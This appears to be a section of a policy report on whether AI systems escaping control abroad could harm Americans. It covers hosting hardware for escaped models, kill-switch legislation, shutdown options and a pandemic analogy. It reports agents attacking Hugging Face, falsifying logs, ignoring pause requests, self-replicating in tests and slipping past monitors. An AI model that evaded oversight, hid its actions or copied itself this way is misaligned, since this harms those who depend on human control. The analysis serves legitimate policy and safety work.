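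### Doubts about today's systems and about future ones

The best-known sceptical position is that AI matters a great deal but controlling it is not a new kind of problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call it a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, so they could be right about current AI but wrong about the future.

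Their thesis describes the systems of July 2026 fairly well. The agents ran on their developers' computers and depended on them. The attack on Hugging Face slowed when the runs of the main coordinators ended, and Opus 4.6 stopped when its allowance ran out. Anthropic reported that in its first three cases no Claude model had copied itself outside the company's control. The agents on OpenAI's board got in one another's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. Most of the remedies were familiar from computer security, such as separate networks, better alarms and clear rules about who may stop a run. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software that accompany its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

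The same events also give some reason to doubt the description. Electricity does not recruit help or falsify its own records, and a safety procedure designed for a passive tool would miss both. Several competent organisations also failed to take ordinary precautions that were available in June and July. People can remain in control of a technology in principle but lose control of it in practice because of haste or cost. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is a case for better regulation and engineering, much as Klonick argues, and that nothing about the agents made such measures futile.

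James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, is sceptical of reasoning from superintelligence, and there is good reason for caution. If a writer defines a system as able to outwit every safeguard, loss of control follows from the definition. The argument then depends entirely on whether and when anyone can build such a system, and a vivid description of what it would do is not evidence of either. A policy justified only by that description could be expensive and address a danger that never arises.

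The first premise, however, requires only a system that is hard to stop for long enough to do great harm. Systems well short of superintelligence might qualify if they had access to power grids or hospitals. Anyone who accepts this version of the premise still has to estimate how quickly AI systems are changing. In August OpenAI warned that its next generation of models, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities. It has since released those models, so observations from July of what agents could and could not do already describe an earlier generation.

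Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would look stronger if laboratories kept testing more capable models under the new precautions without further escapes, and weaker if agents got past working monitors and strict isolation at a careful laboratory. The July incident was not a test of either possibility, because OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluation and its staff let the run continue after the June alert.

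## How the harm would reach Americans, and whether it could be kept out

An AI system that escaped human control abroad could harm Americans by breaking into their networks or by running copies of itself in many countries. American companies already use foreign models, so hidden flaws in those models could do harm even if no system escaped. An accident abroad could also start a harm that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic, or set off a military crisis.

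### Break-ins from abroad

To attack an American network, an AI system needs an internet connection, the skill to find a way in, and enough time before somebody stops it. It can send commands from the computers where it started, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face, so a national border adds little difficulty.

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system that escaped its developers abroad and then damaged an American organisation. The nearest cases are attacks that people ordered. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites Anthropic's high-confidence conclusion that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's models for a largely autonomous cyberattack. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking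 tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to press accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

Both cases are relevant to the third premise, because large banks spend heavily on security and the attacker apparently got in without a frontier American model. But both are cases of misuse, so they aren't evidence of how often laboratories lose control of AI.

To do great harm, an AI system that gained access to a network would also have to reach equipment on which lives depend, and that equipment would have to accept commands from the network. An intruder in a hotel's booking system, for example, can steal data and money but cannot cut off anyone's water. The breaches of the banks and Hugging Face caused no reported deaths.

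### Chinese models inside American products

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

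- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

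Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 product on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In response to the inquiry, Airbnb said its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models.

Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending records are little help in measuring it. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that much of the use is hard to track, because a firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

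A hidden flaw in such a model can reach American firms more easily than an escaping system, which must get out, find computers and keep running against their owners' wishes. The firms installed the flawed model themselves, pay for its electricity and give it access to their records. Every copy has the same flaw, so if the model is popular, one unusual input or date could cause failures at many companies on the same day.

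Each company can legally and practically switch off its own copy of the model, and a failure it stopped promptly would be a malfunction rather than a loss of control. The danger is greater where a company does not know which model its supplier used, or where the model does work that nobody else could take over within six months. No large accident of this kind has come to light.

The same reasoning applies to a popular American model, which might have more users and so cause more simultaneous failures. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the chairs' 12 recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, would help a company find a flawed model from any country, while the bar would remove only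 Chinese ones. The risk that a developer planted a flaw on purpose might still justify the bar, but planting one would be sabotage, which is a form of misuse rather than a loss of control.

### Physical harm and military crises

To culture a pathogen or damage a dam, an AI system needs materials, equipment, and either people who will act for it, knowingly or not, or machines that it can command. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) writes that a system capable of threatening human survival might have to be deeply connected to important physical and digital systems and able to keep going without human maintainers. All present systems depend on people to repair their power supply and replace their chips.

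A contagious disease would need much less, because one successful act could be enough and the disease would then spread without a computer. Switching off the AI would not end the outbreak, and neither firewalls nor a lead in AI would keep it out of the country. No AI system has caused such an outbreak. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how ready the federal government was for AI emergencies, but its biological scenario was one of misuse, in which people got round a public model's safeguards. A loss of control could conceivably end the same way, but it would take more steps, so the evidence for it is weaker.

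The system could cause a military crisis without reaching the United States if a nuclear-armed government responded badly, for instance by mistaking an accident for an attack. This has not happened either, although RAND has rehearsed something close to it. In an exercise described in its *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed above all to establish who or what was responsible, because other countries' responses would depend on it. An exercise can show what officials would want to know, but not how likely the event is.

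### Copies in other countries

An AI system that copied its weights to outside computers could survive the shutdown of the laboratory that built it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that such a system could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down if it could also obtain computers and adapt to attempts to stop it. The paper adds that some systems that can copy themselves might spread widely but be unable to do large-scale harm.

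Researchers have seen AI systems copy themselves only in tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), several publicly available models broke into test machines and set up working copies of themselves there. The paper notes that a frontier system acting on its own initiative would also have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards, and might then need much more hardware than the small models in the tests.

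### How many places could host a large model

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much hardware a large current model needs. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Most take up half a byte each and some take up more, so the released files total about 1.56 terabytes.

A typical new laptop has about 16 gigabytes of working memory. The weights alone would fill the memory of nearly 100 such laptops:

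1,560 ÷ 16 = 97.5

Anyone can store the model's files on a cheap two-terabyte drive, but the model can't do anything unless it is running. To run at a useful speed, it needs its weights in fast memory, on chips with very fast links between them. A hundred laptops connected over the internet would be far too slow for most purposes.

The H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Twenty of them could just hold the weights, and three servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running the model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find hidden AI computers, gives the rated power of one such server as 10.2 kilowatts. Three would draw about 31 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 25 American homes. Newer chips have more memory, and AMD has shown how to run Kimi K3 on eight of its own. One room at a university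 or a small company could therefore be a suitable site.

Estimating the number of such sites takes more guesswork. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported Epoch AI's estimate that just over 60 giant data centres, in operation or under construction, had the computing power of 12 million H100s. This was about 27 per cent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a total of about 44 million H100s:

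12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million

By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The other 56 per cent was equal to about 25 million H100s. If the remaining sites average 10,000 H100s each, there are about 2,500 of them; if they average 1,000, there are about 25,000. These averages are guesses, and the total may be too high because some of the giant sites were unfinished. A reasonable estimate is that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of sites could host Kimi K3, while more than a billion personal computers could not.

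Copies of a model this large could therefore spread widely among data centres, but not to nearly every computer. Each potential host has an owner who pays for its electricity, and usually a technician. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. American authorities could therefore inspect most of the likely hosts without asking another government, but most of the hardware suitable for an escaped foreign system is also in America.

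Removing a rogue AI would also not be easy, even if it could run only on scarce hardware. A copy running on 24 chips would use only 0.024 per cent of a data centre with 100,000, so if it had stolen a valid customer's login, it might look like an ordinary customer. If the system had reached 2,500 sites and their owners cleaned 99 per cent of them, 25 copies would remain. Some of these might be in countries whose governments could not find them or did not want to help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count in which 30 countries had public cloud-computing centres with suitable types of chip.

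Smaller models change the estimate considerably. The table compares Kimi K3 with two models that copied themselves in the tests.

| Model | Parameters | AI chips needed | Approximate rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 24 H100s | $60–96 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 2 H100s | $5–8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 1 A100 | $1–2 |

If chips for Kimi K3 rent at the same price as those for the larger Qwen model, running one copy would cost about $530,000 to $840,000 a year. An escaped system would have to earn or steal that money, or avoid paying. A model that fits on one chip needs far less money and could run on far more machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years, most of them with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the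 27-billion-parameter model would take up 13.5 gigabytes and could run on a good gaming computer.

Small models are also less capable, so the models that can spread furthest are not the ones that could do the most harm. This protection may not last. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that ten V100s, an older type of chip outside American export controls, could power every kind of attack it considers, including voice-cloning scams and large networks of fake social-media accounts. These are again forms of misuse, but the paper also finds more broadly that smaller and smaller models can reach a given level of ability. A dangerous model today has a few thousand possible hosts, but an equally dangerous one later could have millions, even if nobody built another data centre.

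### The AI Kill Switch Act

American companies have no legal duty to keep the ability to shut down their own models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu cited that case, but the bill text on his website is dated 13 July, before the admission.

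The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require certain companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. If DHS determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the records of what the model did, and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then check that it had. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

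The initial definitions cover a company only if it offers a model to others, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year, and the computing power used to develop the model cost more than $100 million. DHS could revise these definitions by rule.

The bill would count an incident if a model interfered with a lawful shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor, or, without its developer or operator intending it, caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also counts a "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

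All these incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The attack began in a structured test, though a lawyer could argue that it was no longer one once the agents reached another company's servers. Read literally, the initial definitions would also exclude the research model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI never offered it to customers or earned revenue from it. DHS could fix this by rule, but the first version of the law might not cover the kind of system that has caused the worst known incident.

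Open-weight models are a larger gap. In an interview his office posted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them, because once a company releases the weights, other people can change the model as they like. A shutdown order works only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop a copy of Kimi K3 in a stranger's server room or a copy of a secret American model that had already got out.

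The bill's reach abroad is limited too. DHS could investigate outside the United States where the law allowed, and a foreign company with large enough sales might meet the definition of a covered company. But fines would not make a laboratory in Beijing obey a DHS order unless the laboratory had American business to lose. The bill would therefore do most to reduce the danger from American companies, which is still useful because most of the strongest systems are American. It would do little to show whether the United States could keep out harm from elsewhere.

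### The order against Anthropic's models

The government had already stopped public use of a leading model without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed concerns that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night, as Fortune (2026) reported.

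On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and approved its use by a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had previously advised that remote use of software on someone else's servers was not an export, and a company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lieu said the department had used export law "awkwardly" and offered his bill as a clearer source of authority.

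The episode shows that officials can make a cooperative American company withdraw a model worldwide within hours. It shows less about loss of control, because the concern was misuse, the models were not resisting, and Anthropic held the weights. The order also restricted only who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop running them. A similar order in July would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were running in an internal test with no customers using them.

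### Stopping a system that has already spread

Once copies are running in several countries, "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested building an off switch into the hardware, using AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. If the authorities stopped renewing a chip's licence, any model on it would stop, whoever had installed it. This approach takes advantage of the scarcity of suitable hardware, but countries would have to agree to fit the mechanism to all advanced chips and make it hard to defeat. Chips already sold without it would keep running, and so would small models on ordinary computers.

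In a RAND study, Vermeer considers three kinds of response the United States could try alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

He first examines cutting network links, which might stop the system from spreading further or coordinating its copies. Governments could try to disrupt how networks find routes to one another, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchange points. But no single authority controls the routes, and many of the main network companies are probably outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's top level have their headquarters in America, so it looks easier to reach, but other computers keep copies of its entries, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. There are too many physical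 links to cut them all, with more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned.

Vermeer notes that acting only on American network companies might isolate the United States from the rest of the world. This would be the most direct way to keep a foreign AI out, but it would have to happen before any copy entered the country. It would also disrupt payments, hospitals and military communications, among other things. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

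The second response is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and the walls of a data centre might protect the machines that mattered most. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people need to survive. The detonations would appear to other nuclear powers to be the start of a nuclear attack, so trying to stop an AI this way could cause a military crisis.

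The third is to release other AI programs against the rogue system. Some would occupy computers so that the rogue system could not use them, and others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but it remains speculative. A program restricted enough to be safe might lose to an unrestricted opponent, and loosening the restrictions enough for it to win might let it escape control too.

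Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning matter most. This supports the third premise for the worst case, but he assumed that case from the start. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre or separating one network from the rest, because they lack global reach. Such measures could be enough against a system that needed 24 advanced chips and had reached only a few dozen known sites.

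### Could better American AI contain a weaker foreign system?

Critics of the third premise can argue that a system lost in China would probably be less capable than the AI defending American networks. American companies are some months ahead and have far more computing power. Vermeer mentions that defenders could use whole data centres openly, while a rogue system would have to rely on whatever capacity it could steal. Defenders also know their own networks and can call on the police and, as a last resort, turn off the electricity.

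Recent events show how a lead might help. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Those five months gave anyone with access to Mythos Preview time to find and repair weaknesses before a comparable system became available to everyone. The June exemption for infrastructure operators had the same rationale.

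Some researchers think safeguards for American critical and digital infrastructure could work even against superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about them. If they held, they would work against a rogue system from any country and against most deliberate attackers, without anyone having to verify what a foreign laboratory was doing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, favour resilience for more cautious reasons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to prepare to withstand a dangerous transition to AGI, whichever course it takes, rather than rely on winning the race or slowing it.

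A lead in AI ability protects a network only if the network's operators use it. Some of the banks, hospitals and water companies that would need security fixes lack expert staff, and some run equipment that they can rarely switch off to update. Security fixes can also help attackers. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model was several months behind the frontier, but it could do this because the security fixes revealed the flaws.

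The chance of a breach also rises with the number of attempts. Suppose American defences stop 99 per cent of serious intrusion attempts, each independent of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An AI system can make many attempts with little effort, so keeping out every intrusion is unlikely. A second layer of defence could still keep an intruder from reaching anything vital, so this does not make a catastrophe likely. The case for containment is therefore stronger if it relies on limiting damage, through separate networks, manual controls and backups, than if it requires keeping every intruder out.

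Detection is another weak point. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by its own models. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten tests, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks to be hard to spot, in a setting it knew well. Defenders facing an unfamiliar foreign system might do worse, although they would be looking for damage as well as suspicious behaviour.

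Using AI for defense also depends on being able to trust it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a contribution to an online debate, describes the optimistic view that AI systems which reliably do what people want could fight as hard as a rogue one, so the larger side should win. Its author doubts this, partly because the view assumes that developers have already learned to make such systems. If they have not, a country that gives its defensive AI broad powers over its networks to keep out a foreign rogue AI risks losing control of its own.

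Americans could plausibly keep out the harm from a foreign system if it were some months behind American ones and attacked through computer networks, provided that they prepared in advance. Those defenses would not help much against an epidemic or a nuclear crisis. The case that the harm could be kept out is weakest when the system that escapes control is American, because the defenders might then have nothing more capable to use against it.

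## The comparison with pandemics

People who compare AI to pandemics usually mean that a system outside human control could spread from country to country, so that an accident in a foreign laboratory would become an American problem. This is different from the danger that an AI system could help someone make a pathogen and cause an epidemic. The comparison explains well why a laboratory accident with AI would matter to people everywhere and why a government might hide it. It is a poorer guide to how an AI system would spread, because large models need computers that few people own.

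### Who makes the comparison, and why

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, published two days after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington, Y. Tony Yang (2026) argued that commentators were judging the summit by the wrong standard. The leaders had agreed to a formal dialogue about AI, and the American side had proposed a channel for reporting serious incidents. Yang, a professor of health policy at George Washington University, thought most people had in mind the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline suits nuclear weapons because only a few states have them, and they keep them in known places under a chain of command. Yang wrote that most AI risk is different, and he wanted an early-warning system instead.

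His evidence includes figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Chinese models handled a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 and a majority by September. In developing countries their share was about two-thirds. A hotline between two capitals would indeed miss most of the places where those models could go wrong. But the models spread as a popular export does, with developers choosing them and server owners agreeing to run them. The figures are therefore not evidence of contagion, which needs no such consent.

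China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Karson and Koh, of the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point this out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* and draw partly on public health for their own proposals. A commentator in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, urged China and the United States to treat AI safety as a shared goal, "much like nuclear reactor safety or pandemic surveillance."

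Some American writers use the comparison to argue about domestic AI rules. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), likens AI developers to scientists who do *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, retells the year's AI escapes as leaks of novel viruses from rival laboratories. She mocks AI companies for regulating themselves and notes that virologists must obey institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. Her point would hold even if no AI system could spread like a virus, because an operator can be reckless with a local danger.

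### Which laboratory accidents spread

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people before health workers stopped it in July 2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories in three cities. In Singapore, a graduate student caught it that summer from a contaminated sample of a different virus. In December a researcher in Taipei caught it while cleaning up spilled waste, and flew to a conference in Singapore before he felt ill. Neither infected anyone else.

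The third escape, in Beijing in the spring of 2004, spread further. Two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill, and one infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the disease on. Nine people caught it in all. Investigators from the World Health Organization (WHO) could find no single accident that explained both researchers' infections and suspected two separate breaches of biosafety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *If COVID-19 resulted from a Chinese lab leak*. The authorities quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended.

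An influenza strain that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 reached the United States by January 1978, and its descendants circulated until 2009. The strain was almost identical to viruses from about 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so 27 years of ordinary spread would have changed it a good deal, and most researchers therefore think that somebody had kept it in a freezer. Some suspect that it escaped through a laboratory accident, and others through a trial of a vaccine whose live virus was not weak enough, but no government has admitted to either.

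Two years later a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, nearly all of whom had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. Inhaled anthrax kills most people who don't get prompt treatment, but it does not normally pass from person to person. The deaths stopped within weeks, and nobody in the United States fell ill.

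The Sverdlovsk accident killed far more people at the outset than all three SARS escapes together, yet it threatened no other country. The 1977 flu strain was much milder but spread around the world because it was contagious. Without contagion, a laboratory accident can remain a local tragedy. Even a contagious pathogen may get no further than a few patients if doctors recognise it and isolate them, as happened after the SARS escapes. Doctors and governments failed to contain COVID-19 in this way, and it spread beyond the country where it first appeared, infecting people regardless of nationality. About 1.2 million Americans died, roughly three times as many as in the Second World War.

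AI systems have already caused harm across borders without copying themselves. According to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), news broke during Xi's visit that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The model needed only a network connection to reach them. A pathogen has to reproduce to spread across the world, but an AI agent can reach another continent while running on a single machine. An agent that also copied itself would be more persistent, since the copies could outlast the original.

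An essay for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, instead likens the 2026 escapes to industrial accidents, most of which are contained within the factory site. This fits the modest damage and the developers' ability to end the runs, but it fits less well with the break-ins at outside organisations, some of them abroad. Like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, these incidents have so far ended without reproducing, but geography did not limit their reach as the wind limited the spread of the anthrax.

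### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure contagion by the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Suppose 100 people have a disease. If R is 0.8, they infect 80 others, who infect 64, and by the tenth round there are about 11 new cases:

100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11

If R is 1.25, the tenth round has about 930 new cases:

100 × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 931

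If each round takes five days, the two outbreaks would be this far apart after 50 days. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1 and grows until something slows it if R is above 1.

R depends on people's behaviour as well as on the pathogen. SARS had an R of about 3 when it spread unchecked, and isolating patients pushed R below 1. That worked because most SARS patients passed on the virus only after they were plainly ill. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they had any symptoms, so they had often passed on the virus by the time doctors isolated them.

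For an AI system, the counterpart of an infected person is an active copy, or any other AI agent working with the group, that can help to add more. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a simple mathematical model of such a population. In each round the agents try to gain access to more computers or to recruit other agents. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the agents disappear because somebody detects them, shuts them down or cuts off their computing budget. The population grows if κp is greater than μ. Since an agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average, the number that each adds over its lifetime is

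R = κp ÷ μ

If a successful attempt adds two agents for each existing one, and a quarter of the agents disappear in each round, the population grows only when the chance of success is above 12.5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance gives an R of 0.8, so the population shrinks, while a 20 per cent chance gives an R of 1.6.

If the agents work separately, p depends only on each agent's ability, but if they share discoveries and divide the work, p also rises with the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka show that a small group may then die out while a larger group of identical agents keeps growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. A respiratory virus with an R above 1 has no such threshold, so one traveller can start an epidemic. For AI agents, the number that escape together might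 decide the outcome, so a safe test of ten agents would reveal little about a thousand. Crawley and Tanaka recommend enlarging test populations gradually, in controlled conditions, and measuring how their hacking ability grows.

They offer their model as a toy theory, not a forecast. It assumes that computers and stolen logins never run short and that a larger group is no easier to detect. In practice, shortages and easier detection would slow growth, so the model probably makes a takeoff look easier than it would be. They suggest letting κ and μ change with population size, but there are no real-world measurements to use.

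Nobody has measured R for an AI system at large on the internet, because no such system is known to have sustained itself there. The attack on Hugging Face gives only a hint of what R might be. Crawley and Tanaka count the recruiting of agents already running as growth, and by that measure the group on OpenAI's message board grew very fast. But the group could recruit only agents that OpenAI had already started on its own computers. In simulations with groups of AI agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an infection passed from one agent to the next and found that a few agents did most of the spreading.

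### Planning, computers and off switches

A virus and an AI system differ in what spreads, what slows the spread, who sees it first and who can stop it. Three of these differences are large, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

An AI agent can look for weaknesses, hide what it has done and change its method when a defence works. A virus may evolve to evade immunity, but it cannot plan a way around checkpoints. Some of OpenAI's agents built tools to falsify the logs of their own actions, which made them harder to trace, as infection without symptoms did with COVID-19. In the model above, planning could both raise p and lower μ. The ability to plan makes AI more dangerous and is the main reason to doubt that methods borrowed from epidemic control would be enough. Agents can also refuse to take part in an attack, which offsets the danger slightly. Some of the agents in July judged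 the attack out of bounds and left it, and developers may be able to train more of them to do so.

The second large difference is the number of possible hosts, which makes AI less dangerous, at least for now. Nearly all of the world's eight billion people could catch COVID-19, and many of them boarded aeroplanes while infected. A large current model could run at no more than a few tens of thousands of sites. In Rasmussen's satire, the first escaped virus outgrows its resources and dies, which is a reasonable illustration of how scarce hardware limits an escaped model. This limit weakens as smaller models become more capable. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), also describes an experimental worm, built by researchers, that runs its AI model on the chips of the computers it infects. A copy of a model can stay on a computer until somebody deletes it, whereas a patient usually clears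 a respiratory virus within weeks.

The third difference is that an operator may be able to switch an AI system off. OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their runs, whereas nobody could have recalled the 1977 influenza strain once it was circulating. This makes AI less dangerous as long as the system depends on its operator's machines and the operator knows that something is wrong. OpenAI did not know for more than a week. If a system running abroad threatened Americans, they would depend on a foreign operator to switch it off. The advantage over a virus largely disappears once working copies have reached computers with many different owners, although each owner could still turn off their own machine.

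Today, an escaped AI system would therefore probably spread less easily than a respiratory virus, but it would be harder to track once it had spread. So the pandemic comparison supports the second premise of the shared-vulnerability argument, that harm would cross borders, better than the third, that Americans could not keep it out.

### The duty to report an outbreak

Early warning matters when harm grows exponentially. With an R of 2 and five days between rounds of infection, a 20-day delay lets new cases grow sixteenfold. Governments have accepted a legal duty to give such warnings under the International Health Regulations. The WHO revised these rules after SARS, and the revised version took effect in 2007.

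Patel and George, of Washington University in St Louis, cite Article 6(1) for the central duty. A government must assess unusual health events on its territory and notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that one may be an international emergency. To decide, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO. Some diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notice after a single case. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, but it cannot inspect a country without permission or fine one that fails to report.

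The system worked badly in the first weeks of COVID-19:

- **31 December 2019.** Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on their website. The WHO learned of the cluster from this notice and other public reports, not from a formal notification, and asked Beijing about it the next day.
- **3 January 2020.** China gave the WHO information on 44 cases. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and national health officials told laboratories not to publish on the virus without permission.
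- **11 January.** A Chinese team published the virus's genetic sequence without official approval. Government laboratories had already had the sequence for about a week.
- **20 January.** Chinese officials confirmed that the disease was passing from person to person.
- **30 January.** The WHO declared an international emergency.

The Regulations did not cause these delays, but Melling complains in *Administering Post-COVID Inoculations to Prevent Pandemic* that they did not prevent them either. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) observes that the delays happened even though China had spent years after SARS building a stronger surveillance and emergency system. Hospitals could report a suspicious cluster online directly to national disease officials, but local officials wanted to approve such reports first, and people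 in Beijing learned of the Wuhan cases partly from notices leaked on the internet.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting an outbreak starts only when a government has assessed it, so officials can avoid the duty to report by not learning the facts. Any reporting system for AI would face a similar problem. OpenAI's case was more innocent, but the company likewise couldn't report an attack it didn't know about. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require reports within 15 days, long enough for new infections to grow eightfold if a virus has an R of 2 and each round of infection takes five days. No treaty of similar reach to the one for outbreaks obliges governments to report AI incidents, and *Signals in the Noise* describes existing arrangements for detecting and responding to loss of control as structurally limited.

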